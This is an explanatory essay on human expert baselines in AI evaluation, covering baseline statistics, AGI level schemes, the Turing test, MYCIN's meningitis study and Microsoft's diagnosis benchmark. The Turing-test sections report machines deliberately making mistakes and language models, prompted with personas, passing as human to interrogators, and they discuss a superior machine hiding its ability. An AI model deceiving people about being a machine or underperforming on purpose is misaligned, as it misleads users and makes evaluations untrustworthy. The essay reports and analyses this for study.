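# Human expert baselines in AI evaluation: what they measure and when they stop working

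## What a human expert baseline is

A human expert baseline is a measurement of how well skilled people perform a task. Researchers in AI companies, universities and government institutes use it as the reference for a machine's performance on the same task. The tasks usually come as a benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions or assignments with a rule for scoring the answers. In a typical result, the model scores 65 percent and specialists in the field average 55 percent.

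Evaluators compare a model's score with a human score because the model's score means little alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capability, gives the example of a model that scores 60 percent. A reader cannot tell from that score how much real-world risk the model poses. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, makes the same point about a score of 10 percent, which could be strong or poor.

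Evaluators also often use an older model as the reference. McCaslin and colleagues warn that this can lead to what they call ratcheting, where each new model looks only a little better than the last while the absolute level of performance climbs to something worrying. Human performance changes more slowly, and it also makes the score easier to relate to the world outside the test, since people have a fair idea of what a trained virologist can do in a laboratory.

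A test score is weaker evidence of wider ability in a model than in a person. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about the ability in question. Someone who passes a hard virology exam almost always knows a good deal that the exam didn't test, but a model may pass without that other knowledge. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, a research group that tried in 2026 to place people and models on one scale, observes that a person who can solve a doctoral chemistry problem can be trusted to answer a common-sense question about time or space, while models routinely solve the harder problem and fail the easier one. It warns that "expert level" on a benchmark does not mean a model can replace experts at work.

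### Four roles for the expert

Experts enter these comparisons as judges, as rivals, as authors of the answer key, or as a unit of measurement.

A human judge decides whether a machine's output is good, or whether it came from a person. Alan Turing's 1950 imitation game used people in this way, though his interrogators were not specialists. A human rival does the same task as the machine so that evaluators can compare the results. This is the simplest form of baseline, and evaluators call the people they recruit for it baseliners.

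The answer key is the set of answers that count as correct, and experts usually write or check it. People therefore set the standard even when no human score is compared with the model's. A model that scores 100 percent has matched the key on every question, and a model loses a mark for a correct answer wherever the key is wrong.

Some measures use human skill as their scale. A time horizon, for instance, is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, at which a model succeeds with a stated probability. Similarly, safety policies may define a capability threshold, the level of ability that triggers safeguards, by what a person with certain training could do.

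Many evaluations use experts in several of these roles at once, and it matters which role the experts can no longer fill. A test can still be valid after a model outperforms every expert it is compared with, but its scores become unreliable once the model knows more than the experts who wrote the answer key.

### The choices that fix a baseline

A result such as "experts scored 70 percent" describes how particular people performed under particular conditions, and choosing other people or conditions would have given a different number.

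The most obvious choice is whom to recruit. McCaslin and colleagues point out that "expert" can be interpreted in many ways, and in their standard they ask developers to state each group's field, its education or experience, and how the developer found the participants. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's collection of published baselines lists two specialist scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant fields scored 81.2 percent, and doctoral-level experts whom OpenAI recruited scored 69.7 percent. Whether a model that scores 75 percent outperforms experts therefore depends on which group is used as the baseline.

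The number of people tested also matters, and it is often tiny. The same collection has two human scores for MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. One computer science doctoral student scored 40 percent, and one three-time gold medallist of the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90 percent. The collection's expert figure for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, is an estimate by the benchmark's makers.

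A baseline also depends on the experts' tools, time and pay. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate good reporting with an invented study: fifteen scientists with doctorates have eight hours, internet access without AI assistants, $200 an hour, and a bonus that rises with their score. They average 62 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 51.7 to 72.3. The microbiologists among them score 71.2 percent on questions about modifying pathogens but only 58.3 percent on questions about delivery, so even a well-described group can be expert in only part of a test. The pay is meant to motivate participants, because bored or hurried people score badly. A baseline that is too low makes the model look too dangerous in a safety test, as McCaslin and colleagues note, and too impressive in a product announcement.

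The last choice is which summary of the human scores to report, and it affects how machines are scored. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes tests of 458 members of the public on 135 small games that come without instructions. These people were not experts, but the design problems are the same. Sessions lasted 90 minutes, and players had one attempt at each game and earned about $130 plus $5 for each game they solved. The foundation at first scored machines against the second-best human on each level. In 2026 it switched to the median player because it found that a lucky early move could determine how many actions the second-best player took.

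According to the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the median covers only the players who complete a level. In one of the public games, only two of fourteen players reached the end, so the median player on its final level is the slower of those two, who still did better than the twelve who never finished. Similarly, the foundation's statement that humans can solve 100 percent of the games means that at least two people finished each game. It doesn't show whether a typical person would finish them all.

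### Six experts and one model

In an invented example, six experts score 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 80 percent on a test, and a model scores 65. Whether the model beats the expert baseline depends on how the experts' scores are summarized.

The experts' mean is 55, ten points below the model's 65. But six people are a small sample, and their scores vary widely, with a standard deviation of 14.1 points. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of six, or 5.8 points. For a sample this small, the 95 percent interval extends 2.57 standard errors, or 14.8 points, to each side of the mean, so it runs from about 40 to about 70. The model's score lies inside that interval, so the true average of all the experts who might have taken the test could well be 65 or higher.

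| Human reference | Value (percent) | The model's 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 55 | ahead |
| Median | 52.5 | ahead |
| 95 percent interval of the mean | about 40 to 70 | inside |
| Best single expert | 80 | behind |
| Questions that at least one expert answered correctly | 80 or more | behind |
| 95 percent interval without the top scorer | about 40 to 60 | above |

The last row shows that the result depends on whether one expert was available. Without the strongest expert, the mean would have dropped to 50, the interval would have narrowed, and the model would have come out clearly ahead of experts. With eleven experts of the same mean and spread, the interval would extend only 9.5 points to each side, and the model would score just above the interval.

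The pooled figure in the fifth row instead measures what a group knows collectively. Real baselines also use pooled figures. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, for example, lists 35 percent as the human score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Teams totalling about forty people solved that share of the problems between them in four and a half hours with internet access, so every individual participant may have solved far fewer.

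Each of these summaries suits a different question. A hospital that wants to know whether a model would improve on its average consultant needs the mean. Someone who asks whether a machine can do what no person can needs the best expert or the pool. A paper can mislead readers when it computes one summary and describes it in words that suit another.

### Attempts to define "expert level"

Several groups have tried to set a single standard for all tasks. In the best-known scheme, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind graded systems by percentile in *Position: Levels of AGI*. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) A "Competent" system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" one at least the 90th, and an "Exceptional" one (originally named "Virtuoso") at least the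 99th. A "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems are compared only with people who have the relevant skill, so one that writes English is compared with adults who are literate and fluent in it.

The model outperformed five of the six experts, or 83 percent, which makes it "Competent" on that test. A baseline of six people is too small to locate the 90th percentile, and locating the 99th takes a hundred or more. The label "Expert" is also odd, since by definition nine in ten skilled adults fall below it.

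The weakness of this definition is the word "skilled". Hundreds of millions of people write fluent English, while the people who can predict a protein's structure form a small profession, so the 90th percentile is a very different standard in the two cases. Morris and colleagues apply the word inconsistently themselves. They rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as "Expert" because its pictures are better than most people could draw, which compares it with the public rather than with illustrators. They proposed no benchmark, and their rating of 2023's chatbots at the lowest level, "Emerging", is now out of date.

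Later schemes mostly stopped using experts as the general reference. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses one well-educated adult, whose abilities it divides into ten equally weighted areas, such as reasoning, memory and mathematics. It excludes the combined knowledge of all such adults, since no individual has it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's successor to the levels, proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, who work under the same conditions and with the same tools as the machine. For each of ten mental faculties, it would report the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms. It also considers a stricter test, beating the best person in the sample, but notes that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

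*From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as median human level on most cognitive tasks. It cites the older "Competent" level for this definition but omits the word "skilled". The median over all adults is a far lower bar than the median over people who can do the task, and on a specialist's test the median adult could score close to chance.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab treated groups of people as if they were models and fitted their published scores to one scale of difficulty. On technical and scientific tests, the groups ranked in the expected order: average people at 0.55, skilled generalists at 1.54, domain experts at 2.54, committees of experts at 2.97 and top performers at 4.53. When the Lab included every benchmark, average people ranked above domain experts, mostly because of missing data. Researchers had given average people common-sense tests, which have historically been hard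 for machines, and had given specialists hard science tests. Most groups had only two to four scores. A general scale of expertise would require the same people to take many different tests, and hardly anyone has funded that.

### How often papers include a baseline

Most benchmark papers report no human baseline. Bean and colleagues had 29 specialists read 445 articles from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, each introducing a benchmark for language models. They report that 32.4 percent included a human baseline, based on 146 entries with one and 305 without. (These counts add up to 451, so their table seems to hold a few more entries than there were articles.) Only 16.0 percent of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. If the two practices were independent, about one paper in twenty would have both.

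The share with an expert baseline must be lower still, because the reviewers asked about human performance of any kind, including that of crowd workers. The sample excluded benchmarks that companies release without peer review. McCaslin and colleagues accept a missing baseline if the developer explains that the comparison is infeasible, for instance because the law forbids the task, or uninformative, because people find the task trivial or weaker models already score far above experts.

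### What a fixed reference assumes

That second excuse implies that baselines can expire. Evaluators measure people once and then compare machines with the result for years, which works only if three assumptions hold.

One assumption is that the people stay the same. McCaslin and colleagues call human performance a "more static" comparison point, which is true relative to how often models are replaced. But working experts now use AI, and the invented study above had to forbid it. A baseline without AI tools describes a way of working that is becoming less common among professionals. If the experts can use AI tools, the baseline measures the person and the machine together, so it will rise whenever the machine improves. Morris and colleagues left the choice open and suggested that it depends on the task. For example, a self-driving car should be compared with drivers who have modern safety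 aids, since those are the drivers it would replace. That seems right for deployment decisions, but it makes comparison across years much harder.

The test must also be able to measure the machine's full range of ability. If experts score 90 percent, a machine can beat them by at most ten points, and faulty questions may reduce that margin. Evaluators call a test saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. ARC-AGI-3's scoring rule creates a similar ceiling. It divides the human number of actions on a level by the machine's, squares the result, and caps it at 1.15. If the human reference is ten actions, a machine that needs nine would score 1.23 without the cap and one that needs five would score 4, but both receive 1.15. The foundation reasonably wants the cap to prevent one brilliant level from hiding several poor ones, but it also means the score shows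 almost nothing about how far a machine has surpassed people.

The remaining assumption is that people can recognise a right answer. Experts need this ability to judge answers or write answer keys, but not to compete with a model when something else settles the result, such as the rules of a game. Automatic grading still depends on the assumption if evaluators follow the International Network's advice to check graders against human judgement on a representative sample. In an example of good practice from McCaslin and colleagues, three microbiologists regrade a tenth of a model's answers, and their marks correlate with the automatic ones at about 0.8. That is reassuring if the microbiologists are right, but a grader that agreed with them perfectly would also mark wrong any correct answer that all three would reject.

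## The Turing test: people as judges of humanness

Judges in the Turing test hold a typed conversation and decide whether a person or a machine is replying. They don't have to know the right answer to anything. The machine has a human rival, who talks to the same judge and tries to come across as human.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) considered the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. The game begins with three people: a man (A), a woman (B) and an interrogator (C), who cannot see the other two and knows them only as X and Y. C questions both, and they type their replies so that C cannot judge by their voices. At the end, C has to say which of them is the woman. B tries to help C, while A tries to make C get it wrong and may lie, for example about the length of his hair.

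Turing then gave A's part to a machine and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as when a man played it. His criterion compares two error rates. If interrogators mistake the man for the woman in 35 percent of games, a machine has to cause mistakes about as often. The man's success at pretending is a human baseline, and Turing expected that measuring it would require counting the correct answers of several interrogators over many games. Later in the paper, he has a man play B against the machine. This is closer to the familiar version, where the judge tries to tell a person from a computer.

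The numbers people usually quote come from a different passage. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of 10⁹ binary digits (125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 percent chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026), a study of models that imitate particular people, points out that this was a forecast, not the criterion. It would be a lenient pass mark, because a machine could pass even if interrogators identified it correctly 70 percent of the time, well above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

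In the BBC radio discussion *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (Newman, Turing and colleagues, 1952), Turing proposed a version of the test with a jury. Each juror questions one hidden player, who may be a person or a machine, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Turing saw that jurors might say "machine" every time to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled, so he required the jury to judge repeatedly and some of the players to be people.

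Turing also made a much longer forecast. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has worked on the broadcast scripts, reports in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he expected it to take at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are compatible if five minutes with an average interrogator is a far easier test than unrestricted questioning.

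### Why the judge is not an expert

Turing said in the broadcast that the jurors "should not be expert about machines". Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces this rule to a 1948 report in which Turing argued that whether something seems intelligent depends partly on the observer's state of mind and training. One person may see intelligence in a machine, while another, who has found out the rules of its behaviour, sees none. An expert would therefore tend to explain the machine's performance away. Gonçalves adds that ordinary judges would register a change in public opinion that specialists might be too close to notice. *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) suggests that Turing chose such jurors to tease critics who were certain of human superiority.

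The rule excludes only people who know about machines, so a professor of literature could presumably sit on Turing's jury. In one of his sample dialogues, the interrogator asks the writer of a sonnet whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day". Turing compares this to a viva voce, the oral examination that shows whether a student understands a subject or has merely memorised it.

Even so, Turing had an ordinary standard in mind. Kabbach (2025), in *Normality and the Turing Test*, reads the "average interrogator" as a statistical abstraction, the mean of many people's judgements, and argues that the intelligence the machine has to imitate is also average.

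### What a better machine has to hide

The test's one fixed requirement is that the interrogator can't distinguish the machine from a person. A machine therefore fails if it does worse than people or visibly better.

Turing's own sample dialogue shows how a machine might avoid this. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34,957 and 70,764. The reply, 105,621, takes about 30 seconds and is wrong; the correct sum is 105,721. Later in the paper, Turing considers the objection that an interrogator could identify the machine by its accuracy in arithmetic. He answers that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes.

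Turing also considered the objection that the game is unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his poor arithmetic, and a machine might likewise think very differently from a person. Turing called this objection very strong, but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play the game well anyway. That is a reasonable defence of what a pass would mean, but a failure is still almost uninformative. The interrogator may have recognised the machine because it couldn't follow the conversation, or because it answered a hard question in half a second.

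Kabbach concludes that chatbots such as ChatGPT are unlikely to pass the Turing test because their makers want correct and exceptional answers. He asks, "who needs machines that make mistakes?" He allows that developers could train a model to make the mistakes that normal people make, but he expects this to be a serious scientific challenge, since they would first have to work out what those mistakes are. Experiments with current models suggest that it is much easier than he expects.

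### Chatbot contests

Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from 1966, was the first program to fool people in conversation on any scale, though it had almost no ability beyond following a script of psychotherapist's prompts. Weizenbaum described his experiment with it as a "striking form of Turing's test". Gonçalves argues that he had changed Turing's question from whether a machine could learn enough to pass for a person to how simple a program could be and still seem intelligent to people. People's readiness to credit such programs with intelligence is now called the ELIZA effect.

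The Loebner Prize, which the entrepreneur Hugh Loebner launched in 1990, mostly attracted programs like Weizenbaum's. In each round a judge typed to a program and a person at the same time and tried to tell which was which. The prize went to the most human-like program, so a program could win without fooling anybody. According to Gonçalves, the psychology graduate Joseph Weintraub won the first three contests with his program PC Therapist. In 1995 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, publicly urged Loebner to "revoke his stupid prize". Minsky admired Turing's paper, but he and his colleagues had treated the test as a definition of the problem and never thought of running it.

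Judges in the contests sometimes mistook the human players, called confederates, for machines, an error that became known as the confederate effect. At the first contest, in 1991, three judges decided that Cynthia Clay, who was answering questions about Shakespeare, was a computer. One of them reasoned that no human would know so much about him. Her expertise counted against her, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to use the test on experts. At the University of Surrey in 2003, each of the two confederates was ranked as a machine by at least one judge.

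Three programmers in Saint Petersburg first developed the chatbot Eugene Goostman in 2001. They presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy so that judges would forgive its faulty English and its ignorance. It convinced 29 percent of the judges at a contest in 2012 that it was human, and 33 percent at another in June 2014. Kevin Warwick, who organised the 2014 event, announced that it had passed the Turing test. He argued that Turing's figure of 70 percent right identifications meant a program needed to fool only 30 percent of judges.

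In IEEE Spectrum, Proudfoot rejects the claim that Goostman passed. She accepts that the disguise was within the rules, since Turing in the 1952 broadcast allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" to appear more human. She objects to the pass mark, which the organisers took from Turing's forecast. His criterion would have required them to compare Goostman's 33 percent with a human player's success rate.

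### Language models in the game

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen made that comparison for language models. They began with a simpler, two-player version, in which an interrogator talks to one hidden partner and decides whether it is human. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) analysed online games in which GPT-4 with its best prompt convinced interrogators it was human 49.7 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent for ELIZA, 20 percent for GPT-3.5 and 66 percent for real people. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reported a controlled repeat with five-minute conversations, in which interrogators judged GPT-4 to be human 54 percent of the time and real people 67 percent.

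Interrogators mistook the real human for a machine in a third of the games, which shows how common the confederate effect is. Whether GPT-4 passed depends on the reference. Its 54 percent passes easily under Warwick's 30 percent rule, and Jones and Bergen also counted it as a pass, but it is 13 points below the human rate. Warwick's mark is also very low, since a script from the 1960s came within eight points of it.

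Their next study, *Large language models pass the Turing test*, restored the third player. They released it in 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. In the study, 126 undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, each played eight five-minute rounds as either an interrogator or a human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen, then had to pick which one was human. A machine that nobody could tell from a person would therefore be picked half the time.

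Jones and Bergen gave the models one of two prompts (Dolan, 2026, *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*). The basic prompt told the model only that it was taking part in a Turing test. The persona prompt told it to act as an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

| Machine | Prompt | Length of conversation | Chosen as the human (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
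| GPT-4.5 | persona | 5 minutes | 73 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 5 minutes | 56 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | basic | 5 minutes | 38 |
| GPT-4.5 | basic | 5 minutes | 36 |
| ELIZA | none | 5 minutes | 23 |
| GPT-4o | basic | 5 minutes | 21 |
| GPT-5 | persona | 15 minutes | 59 |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | persona | 15 minutes | 56 |
| ELIZA | none | 15 minutes | 17 |

With the persona prompt, LLaMa's result was statistically indistinguishable from an even split, while interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human far more often than they chose the real person. They were right in only 27 percent of GPT-4.5's games, well within Turing's forecast of at most 70 percent, though about 25 years later than he predicted.

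GPT-4o's result is at least as informative, because it shows that the test doesn't measure knowledge. GPT-4o could answer far more factual questions than ELIZA, and probably more than any of its judges, yet interrogators picked it as the human no more often than they picked ELIZA.

The interrogators' questions help explain this. Most interrogators made small talk about daily activities, opinions and feelings. They tended to pick the player who made small typing errors, didn't know about some topic, or answered directly and informally. In the 2023 games, Jones and Bergen found that interrogators based 35 percent of their decisions mainly on linguistic style and 27 percent on social and emotional traits. Bergen said in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Kabbach expected "normal mistakes" to be very hard to produce, but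 a description of a character was enough to produce them.

The 73 percent figure means that GPT-4.5 matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than the actual person did, not that it was more human. Kabbach had noted that human players behave as they think they should in order to seem normal, so they are performing too. Interrogators judge both against a shared expectation of how people chat online, and that expectation can change. If enough people learn that models use slang and make typing errors, interrogators will stop treating these as signs of a human.

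### Did the models really pass?

The most serious objection is that the persona prompt gives the model a disguise, whereas Turing's player A is told the aim of the game and has to invent his own. Models given instructions roughly like player A's lost almost two games in three. Bergen interprets this to mean that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

Gonçalves accepts that current models pass, but his reading of Turing supports a stricter rule. He argues that Turing excluded machines built specifically to pass, and wanted human fallibility to emerge from learning, without coaching. In a 1951 lecture, Turing said that arranging a machine's experiences to produce an intended structure would be cheating, almost like hiding a man inside the machine. A persona prompt is certainly coaching, but the model still has to improvise every reply to questions the prompt's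 writer never saw, which ELIZA and Goostman could barely do. So the pass seems genuine, though the people who wrote the prompt deserve part of the credit.

Another objection is that five minutes with an untrained interrogator is the weakest version of the test. A demanding version would resemble the one in the 2002 bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, in which three judges each interview a computer and three people for two hours apiece. Some evidence suggests that stricter conditions matter. When researchers followed Turing's instructions closely with GPT-4-Turbo and set no time limit, all but one of their participants identified the machine. That model was older than GPT-4.5, though, so it's unclear how much of the difference came from the conditions and how much from the model.

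Jones and Bergen tested the effect of time more directly with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations. LLaMa is the best comparison because it used the persona prompt under both time limits, and its score stayed at 56 percent. ELIZA's score fell from 23 to 17 percent. GPT-5's 59 percent is lower than GPT-4.5's 73, but they are different models. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which asked people to distinguish real group discussions from generated ones, found a success rate of 61 percent and no significant effect of length. Extra time seems to help people identify a weak program, but it helps little with a strong one if they spend it on more small talk.

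The evidence on whether skill helps is thin and inconsistent. In the 2023 study, interrogators who knew more about language models and had played more games were better at detecting them. In the three-player study, interrogators' accuracy had no consistent relationship with either self-reported knowledge or chatbot use, according to *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), which reuses the transcripts to test models as judges. Neither study recruited professionals, and Dolan lists a test with computer scientists as future work. The undergraduates did slightly better than the Prolific group, possibly because they could ask each other about life on campus. If so, their advantage came from knowledge of the human witness, which technical training would not provide.

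The medium matters more than either. In the spoken conversations of *Human or Machine?* (2026), judges thought 86.7 percent of English speakers' responses were human, compared with 37.8 percent of the best machine's. In Chinese, the figures were 70.0 and 36.6 percent. Turing deliberately excluded voices because he thought they had nothing to do with thinking, so a machine that fails because of its voice hasn't failed his test. The gap between people and machines may not last, though. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026), in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*, ran 72,191 comparisons with 1,916 human judges on tasks including conversation, image captioning and estimating colours.

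A long test by skilled interrogators is probably still much harder to pass than the published ones, and people who worry about impersonation online should want someone to run it. It is a flawed measure of intelligence, though, because the interrogators would be experts on machines, whom Turing kept off the jury, and they could identify a machine as easily by what it does too well as by what it does badly. Better interrogators make this problem worse, and a strict enough judge would fail every machine that differed from a person in any way.

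### Feigenbaum's specialist judges

Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist at Stanford, proposed a version of Turing's test in which both the judge and the human contestant would be specialists. The test, described in *Some Challenges and Grand Challenges for Computational Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 2003), would examine the quality of a machine's reasoning and ignore its breadth. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply a large store of human knowledge to one narrow field. Some performed at a world-class level, but all would have failed Turing's test because none could have held an ordinary conversation.

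The organisers choose three fields of science, engineering or medicine, such as astrophysics, computer science and molecular biology. In each field, the machine plays against a member of the US National Academies, the country's elite scientific bodies, and another member from the same field judges. The judge doesn't know which player is which and may set problems, ask for explanations or discuss theories, as with a colleague. The players may keep to the jargon of their field so that a weak command of everyday language doesn't give the machine away. The organisers can repeat the game with other pairs of members to improve the statistics. The machine meets the challenge if the judge in at least one of the three fields can't reliably tell it from the human.

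This avoids many of the problems with the chatbot contests. Typing errors and slang would be unlikely to persuade an astrophysicist who had asked for a derivation, and knowing a lot about the subject would no longer look suspicious, as it did in Cynthia Clay's case. The judge can also tell whether an answer is good, which an ordinary interrogator often can't.

The pass rule is weaker. Feigenbaum adapted it from the computer scientist Jim Gray, who had set the goal of winning Turing's game 30 percent of the time, so it too seems to derive from the 1950 forecast. It also counts a judge's failure to prove a difference as a success for the machine. Suppose that each judge plays ten rounds and counts as reliable only with a score that guessing would produce less than 5 percent of the time, which means at least nine right answers. A judge who can spot the machine 90 percent of the time has a 74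 percent chance of reaching nine, and three such judges have only a 40 percent chance of all doing so. The machine would therefore pass 60 percent of the time against judges this good. With thirty rounds each, the judges would need only twenty right answers and the problem would almost disappear, but some of the busiest scientists in the country would have to play ninety rounds between them.

The judge might also recognise the colleague. An Academy's members in any one field are a small group who read each other's papers, so the judge could identify the colleague from a familiar opinion or turn of phrase without assessing the reasoning.

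Feigenbaum himself recognized that a machine far beyond human ability, which he called an ultraintelligent computer, would be easy to tell from the elite scientist, because it would offer sound theories and solutions that no human had yet reached. Using expert judges raises the level at which the test stops working from that of an average person to that of a leading scientist, but a machine above that level can still pass only by hiding its ability. Asking judges which answer is better instead of which is human, while keeping them blind to the source, avoids this problem. Doctors had already done this in the 1970s when they evaluated MYCIN, an expert system that recommended antibiotics.

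## Medical advice: doctors as judges and rivals

MYCIN, a computer program developed at Stanford, often had to choose drugs for a serious infection before a laboratory had identified the organism. Its developers wanted to show that its prescriptions were as reliable as a specialist's. Good doctors often treat the same patient differently, so there was no answer key, and the developers asked specialists to grade the prescriptions. Their first study, on blood infections, gave encouraging results, but these were hard to interpret because the graders disagreed about the best treatment and, without blinding, may have been biased. The second study, on meningitis, addressed the possible bias by blinding the graders. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) published it in *JAMA* as *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer*, and it later reappeared as a book chapter, *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*.

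### Ten patients and ten prescribers

A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital's records. The cases had to include at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, with no more than three viral cases. MYCIN received only a written summary of each case. Five infectious disease specialists on Stanford's faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student received the same summaries, and they could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. Including the treatment that the county hospital's doctors had given, there were ten prescriptions for each case.

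Eight specialists from other institutions, who had all published on managing meningitis, then graded the prescriptions. For each case, they first wrote their own recommendation, then marked each of the ten prescriptions as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The prescriptions came in random order and in a standard format, and the graders did not know that one prescriber was a computer program. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, from eight graders on ten cases.

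| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" (percent) | Cases where most graders accepted the treatment | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 62.5 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60 | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 57.5 | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5 | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 55 | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45 | 3 | 1 |
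| Faculty 5 | 42.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30 | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored highest, at 65 percent, while the five faculty specialists averaged 55.5 percent. It beat the best of them by only two ratings out of 80. A statistical test showed that the ten prescribers were not all equally good, but the student accounted for about half of the variation between them. The study is good evidence that MYCIN prescribed as well as Stanford's specialists for cases like these, but weak evidence that it prescribed better.

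### How disagreement limits the score

MYCIN's score of 65 percent for advice about meningitis is less alarming than it looks, because the graders often disagreed with one another. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the eight graders prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted penicillin with chloramphenicol and rejected penicillin alone. If the first four would also have rejected the combination, no prescription could have been acceptable to more than half the graders. In another case, most graders agreed with MYCIN that the patient needed drugs for tuberculosis, but two rated the drugs unacceptable.

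The highest possible score therefore depends on how the graders split. It is the number of graders who would accept the most popular prescription in each case, added up across the cases and divided by 80. In an invented example, all eight graders would accept that prescription in two cases, six in four cases, five in two cases and four in the last two. The total is 58, so the best possible score is 72.5 percent, and MYCIN's 52 favourable ratings would be about 90 percent of the maximum. A doctor who knew which organism each patient had would face the same limit, and might score below it by prescribing the right drug when the graders expected a different disease.

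Yu and colleagues could have estimated the real limit by asking the eight graders to mark one another's prescriptions, but they report no such marks. The faculty scores give a rough idea of that limit. None of the five Stanford specialists scored above 62.5 percent, although three of them met the study's criteria for graders. Yu and colleagues expected more agreement on routine cases than on the study's ten. In six of those ten, a smear of the spinal fluid had shown no organism, so doctors had to choose drugs from the clinical picture.

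The table's last column is based on whether the treatment would have worked against the organism that doctors eventually identified, not on the graders' opinions. This changes the faculty's ranking, since the highest-rated specialist missed a treatable organism once and the lowest-rated never did. This measure also has a weakness, because doctors can avoid misses by prescribing more drugs than needed. The county hospital's doctors missed nothing, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

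Neither measure shows whether MYCIN's advice would have helped patients recover. Yu and colleagues left that question to later studies in hospitals, but MYCIN never went into routine use.

### Microsoft's diagnosis test

Modern evaluations of medical AI more often use doctors as rivals. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025) compared Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with practising physicians on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal publishes these cases to teach doctors and chooses them partly because they are hard. The study used the journal's published diagnoses as the answer key.

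Earlier tests gave a model the whole case at once, so it didn't have to decide what to look for. Microsoft's benchmark starts with a summary of two or three sentences, such as one describing a 29-year-old woman admitted to hospital with a sore throat and bleeding around the tonsils. The doctor or AI system can then ask questions, order tests, or give one final diagnosis. A language model called the Gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only in response to a specific request. If someone orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the Gatekeeper makes up a plausible result. In early trials it answered "Not Available" instead, which hinted that the request was off track. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's responses and found none that gave away the diagnosis.

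Another model scores the final diagnosis from one to five against the published diagnosis. A four or five counts as correct because it would lead to largely the same treatment. Microsoft's physicians checked 112 of these decisions and disagreed with five, mostly because the model's scoring was too strict.

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading theory, a fourth objects to wasteful spending, and the last checks for errors. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3 model, working without the panel, suspected a reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser before ordering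 any tests, and confirmed the right diagnosis for $795.

| Diagnostician | Correct diagnoses (percent) | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9 | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6 | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9 | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9 | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels combined | 85.5 | $7,184 |

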